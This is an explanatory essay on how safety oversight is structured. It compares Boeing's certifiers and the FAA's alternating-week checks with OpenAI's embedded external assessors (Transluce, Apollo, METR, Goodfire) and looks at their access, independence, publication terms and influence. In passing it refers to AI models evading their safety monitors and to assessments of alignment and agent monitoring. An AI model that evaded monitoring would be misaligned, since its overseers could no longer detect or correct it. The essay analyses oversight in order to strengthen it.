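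After the two 737 MAX crashes, a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees surveyed, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. About 18% of FDA drug reviewers reported pressure in the 2003 survey. The questions were too different for a precise comparison, but pressure is very likely greater inside the company that makes the product.

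Congress ordered an outside review in 2020. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and carried out over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel's February 2024 report, found that Boeing's reorganisation of the certifiers' management had reduced the opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them.

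However, Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom it furloughs first. A certifier who holds up a delivery may never be threatened but can still expect a poor ranking the next year. According to Koenig (2024), employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without fear of retaliation. The panel concluded that this doubt affected how well they could do their work for the FAA.

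To protect its safety team from this pressure, an AI company would have to have people who aren't responsible for a launch decide the team's pay, promotions and layoffs. The review panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). But agreeing to them is easier than getting Boeing to follow them when an aircraft is late.

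The FAA has also taken authority away from Boeing and given some of it back. Each new aircraft must be certified as safe before an airline can fly it. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, the FAA let the company issue them again for both models in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks.

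This is a careful way to widen a permission because it lets the FAA compare the two groups' results. If Boeing's certifiers find far fewer faults in their weeks than FAA inspectors find in theirs, the certifiers are probably missing some. The comparison fails if Boeing can choose which aircraft are ready in which week, so the FAA would have to watch for that. An AI company could test a new automatic reviewer the same way, by sending every second request to a person and comparing what each refuses.

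### Independent, but not shut out

Moving approvers further from the deployers can make them less useful. After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the engineer David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, argued that a safety organisation has to be independent enough to challenge senior managers if it is to withstand production pressure. But it also has to be involved in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and judging whether a shuttle is ready to fly. It needs good information about how work is really done, and it has to pass on what it learns in a form managers can use.

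Early involvement conflicts with independence. Safety staff who attend every planning meeting hear about problems early, but they also come to share the team's goals and deadlines. Those who stay away remain independent but learn of decisions too late to change them. A security team that first hears of a new AI agent the day before launch can formally refuse it, but by then the engineers hold most of the real authority.

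To stop a dangerous request, an approver must both notice it and refuse it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an in-house approver notices 80% of dangerous requests but, because of pressure, refuses only half of those, and so stops 40%. An outsider who refuses every danger it notices, but notices only 30%, stops 30%. If better access lets the outsider notice 60%, it stops 60%. If the company instead protects its in-house approver well enough that the approver refuses 90% of the dangers it notices, the approver stops 72%.

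A company should therefore find out which problem it has before reorganising. If its approvers often see dangers but stay quiet, as some at Boeing may have done, they need protection from the deployers. If they rarely see the dangers, more distance from the deployers will make things worse. Planted requests can help the company tell which problem it has, provided it also asks the approvers privately which requests worried them.

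Berg's risk managers did well at a distance because a mortgage application fits into a standard set of documents. A request to give an AI agent new access often doesn't fit into standard documents, because the danger depends on what else the agent can reach and what other safeguards are in place.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessors of AI models have usually been independent but poorly informed. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage couldn't have caught what led to the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

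In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to drop or cut back the plan, and asked it to honour Altman's promise.

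OpenAI did go ahead. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce has described its terms in the most useful detail, so the table compares it with the auditors in Gujarat and the certifiers at Boeing.

| | Gujarat's auditors, new system | Boeing's certifiers | Transluce at OpenAI |
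|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Random draw | Boeing, under FAA oversight | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays them? | Central fund | Boeing | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing costs and workspace |
| What do they see? | Emissions they measure themselves | The aircraft's design and production, from the inside | Selected models, tests and records |
| Who gets their findings? | The regulator | Boeing and the FAA | A board committee in full; the public with redactions |
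| Can they stop the product? | No, but the regulator can | They can withhold approval | No such power in the published terms |

OpenAI chose the four organisations and, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, must also approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks on someone who will see its most valuable secrets, but a company could also use them to keep out a harsh critic.

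Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious problem with Gujarat's old system, where a factory could punish an honest auditor by withholding next year's fee. But the pilot lasts six weeks, and the two organisations haven't settled the details of the fuller assessment they intend to follow it with in early 2027, so OpenAI could still punish an honest assessor by withholding next year's access. Access may matter more than money to an organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models.

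OpenAI might also hire the assessors. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

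The assessors will have much more access than outsiders normally do. Transluce will get at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' raw written reasoning, and many records from earlier training and tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

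This still falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. An employee who has just seen three colleagues dismissed may well not make contact. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

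GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors cover how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls it gives them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None is mainly about how the company decides what its own agents may do, although pressure from the people who use those agents would be easiest to find there.

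OpenAI's publication terms have improved quickly. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but Transluce can say publicly if a removal affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it asked for and didn't get. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

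Even fair rules can leave readers with little evidence to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know they are relying on its judgement. In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements to check them. AI developers could get a similar check without publishing anything secret by giving a second assessor the same evidence and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion.

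Two of OpenAI's conditions could matter more than redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public can't learn of a problem while there is still time to object to a release. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which gives the company some reason not to refuse without cause. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much less for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

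Transluce can't block a model's release, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. These arrangements make it less likely that bad news will fail to reach senior decision-makers, as happened at NASA. However, the committee belongs to the organisation whose products it oversees, and Transluce's terms don't require the committee to act or to explain why it didn't.

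Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The results from Gujarat support this. Honest reports led factories to reduce pollution in a state where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the previous year. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the factories would have had little reason to change.

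OpenAI could give its assessors more influence without giving them a veto. Before an assessment begins, it could agree with them on a finding that would suspend internal use of a model, such as evidence that the model's monitors miss most attempts to evade them. The committee could still overrule the suspension, but it would have to publish its reasons. Anthropic's staff seem to have become more careful about exemptions once they knew they would have to explain them, and directors might respond the same way.
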